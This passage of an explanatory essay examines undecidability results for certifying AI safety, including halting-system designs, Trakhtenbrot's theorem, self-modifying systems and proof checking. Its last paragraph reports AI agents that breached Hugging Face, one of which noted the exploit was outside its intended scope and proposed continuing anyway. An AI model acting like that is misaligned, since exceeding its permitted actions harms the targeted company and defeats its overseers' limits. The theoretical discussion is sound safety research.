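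They also compare certifying a superintelligence to recognising a Busy Beaver, the machine of a given size that leaves the most symbols on its tape before halting. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt, although such machines are far simpler than any modern AI. The bbchallenge collaboration has since settled all the five-state machines. The comparison is misleading in any case, because recognising a Busy Beaver requires comparing it with every other machine of the same size. The builders of an AI system need a proof about only one program to certify it, and they can design the program with that proof in mind.

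### Systems that always halt

Four researchers at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica have proposed designing systems this way. They set out the idea in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), and published a longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, in *Scientific Reports* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI system whether its outputs will always satisfy the judge.

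Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combining them only in ways that provably preserve this property. These rules can produce infinitely many systems, all of them acceptable. The proposal also requires every system to halt. A language model produces text in a loop, and an agent adds another loop around the model. If either loop never ends, the judge may never receive an output.

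They claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, including whether it always satisfies the judge. This is true of any single run, because we can wait for the output and give it to the judge. But it isn't true in general of a system that can receive infinitely many inputs. Take any program P and input x, and consider:

```
program t(n):
    run P on x for n steps
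    if P has stopped: do harm
    otherwise: print 0
```

This program halts for every n. It does harm for some n exactly when P halts on x, so it is harmless on all inputs exactly when P runs forever on x. Therefore, a method for deciding whether always-halting programs are harmless on every input would solve the halting problem.

A fixed time limit does make the question decidable. A program that must stop within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, so there are only finitely many distinct cases to check. No fixed limit covers the program t, which runs for longer as n grows. Melo and colleagues' own example does have a limit of this kind. It is a neural network whose inputs are all L bits long, so a checker could try all 2ᴸ of them. They suggest keeping such checks to around 2⁸⁰ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take two weeks, but an 80-bit input holds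 only ten characters of text.

Another of their proposals removes the need to check every input. The system passes each output to the judge and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The program's structure is enough to show that its final output always satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside it does. The difficult part is writing the judge. If the outputs are programs, for instance, the judge can't decide in every case whether running them would do harm, so it too has to reject some harmless ones.

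Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system really pursues that goal, and whether a system pursues the goal its designers specified is the question their paper set out to address. A counter that cuts the program off doesn't need this assumption. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes it possible to check whether a system is acceptable.

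### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI systems to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem of certifying their safety. The static part of the paper claims that no method can infallibly certify the safety of a sufficiently expressive AI system in every case and within a practical amount of time. For unlimited inputs, the claim relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and for finite machines, on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

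Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, meaning a finite collection of objects with relations among them. One such statement is that if each object points to exactly one object, and no two point to the same one, then every object has something pointing to it. This is true in any structure with n objects, because n arrows that land on different objects must reach all n. It is false for the infinite collection 0, 1, 2, ..., where each number points to the next and nothing points to 0.

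The proof is another reduction. For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement H that describes a halting run. It specifies the starting tape, requires each step to follow from the one before by M's rules, and requires M to reach its halting state. A halting run fills only a finite table, so H is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. "Not H" is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed all the statements true in every finite structure would eventually confirm each machine that never halts, and no program can do that.

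Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations. An exhaustive search can check a safety property on any one configuration, though it may take an impractical amount of time. No program can decide, for every property, whether it holds on all configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety guarantee for an AI that can modify itself must cover all of them, because the AI's next configuration could be any of them.

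Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns arbitrary statements, so CSER's reply applies to it too. The argument about arrows took one sentence and covered finite structures of every size. An engineer might similarly prove that one design is safe on hardware of any size. The static claim is therefore correct about a single method that must judge every system, but it need not apply to a method that may decline to answer or that covers only a restricted class of systems.

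### Systems that change themselves

The dynamic part of the paper concerns whether a safety certificate can survive self-modification. A rule Φ turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules and safety properties, no program can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The main condition is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

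The paper then concludes that even if we know x is safe, no program can decide whether Φ(x) is. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. There, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ produces a version that answers only input 0. The only undecidable question is whether x is safe. Anyone who knows that x is safe also knows that Φ(x) isn't, because Φ makes every safe program unsafe.

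The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and the new version answers input 0 with whatever the old one returned on input 1. Knowing that the old version is safe doesn't help us determine whether the new one is safe, and no program can determine this in every case.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and is therefore no longer general. But a calculator could keep changing indefinitely, with its kth version adding numbers of up to k digits and rejecting longer ones, and one short proof could still cover every version. A calculator is not a general intelligence, so this example leaves open whether a general system could have such a proof. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the changes a system may make to itself can avoid the theorem,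 though this somewhat limits self-improvement.

A much simpler program could in principle certify an AI system by checking a proof of safety that the system supplies, provided that such a proof exists and the system can find it. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The bbchallenge collaboration took about two years to find its proof of S(5), but the proof assistant Coq can check every step automatically. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this difference when he argues that any supervisor good enough to check a general AI must also be a general AI, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end.

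The paper's warning about testing is more convincing. Version t of a system might behave correctly on inputs 0 to t and badly on all others. If testers try only inputs 0 to t on each version t, every version passes but none is safe. Any method that observes only finitely many outputs has this problem. A checker that reads the program could find the point where its behaviour changes.

### Obstacles with other causes

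Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, whose survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023, sort the limits on AI into five kinds:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deduction | No program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program |
| Indistinguishability | Different preferences can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants |
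| Induction | Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other |
| Trade-offs | No voting system can have every property that people might reasonably want |
| Intractability | Some functions are exponentially hard to learn for networks with a single hidden layer |

Undecidability belongs to the first row, where Brcic and Yampolskiy place the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues as a consequence of Rice's theorem. They warn that some other results on their list lack a rigorous proof or depend on narrow assumptions. For example, a proof that people can't control a superior intelligence would also show that people can't control themselves.

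The argument is that a 100 per cent guarantee of safety is impossible, though probabilistic guarantees are attainable. The two reasons given are that deduction has limits and that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. Only the second justifies the conclusion, because a proof about a machine's effects is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world. The limits of deduction still allow proofs about particular programs.

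*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Some questions about a system that can run any program are undecidable, but the system may still be predictable in the situations its users care about.

We can separate undecidability from the other obstacles by imagining it removed. Suppose every AI system had a fixed limit on its running time, so that a long enough search could settle any question about its outputs. Suppose also that the people checking it had a halting oracle, which could give the result of that search in one step.

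| Obstacle | With a fixed time limit | With a halting oracle too |
|---|---|---|
| No one method works for every program | removed | removed |
| Trained networks are too large to check | remains | removed |
| People disagree about what counts as harm | remains | remains |
| Nobody can fully predict effects on the world | remains | remains |

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, discusses all of these. On size, he cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are passing on their inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula. But the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each extra unit, and large networks have many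 units.

Großmann also cites a 2026 result about a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In the worst case, checking simple properties of these networks takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network's description. This limit is proved, so no cleverer method can remove it. He notes that worst-case results don't mean that every restricted system is hard to check.

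The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues defines harm as a single instruction that either runs or doesn't. Real systems have no such instruction, and people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Großmann adds that people's values change over time, partly because of AI. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. By the standards of the time, this would have looked like exactly what its users wanted. If transformers later did great damage, a definition based on consequences would count the invention as harmful, although nobody could have known that in 2000.

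Even with an agreed definition, the checker needs an accurate model of the world. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This is harmless as far as anyone knows, but it could become dangerous if a new disease turned out to rely on a similar interaction. A proof about the program couldn't have taken this into account. Systems that are each harmless can also do damage together, so certifying them one at a time wouldn't be enough.

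Some failures are easy to recognise without overcoming any of these obstacles. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It then proposed continuing anyway, because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were already doing it.
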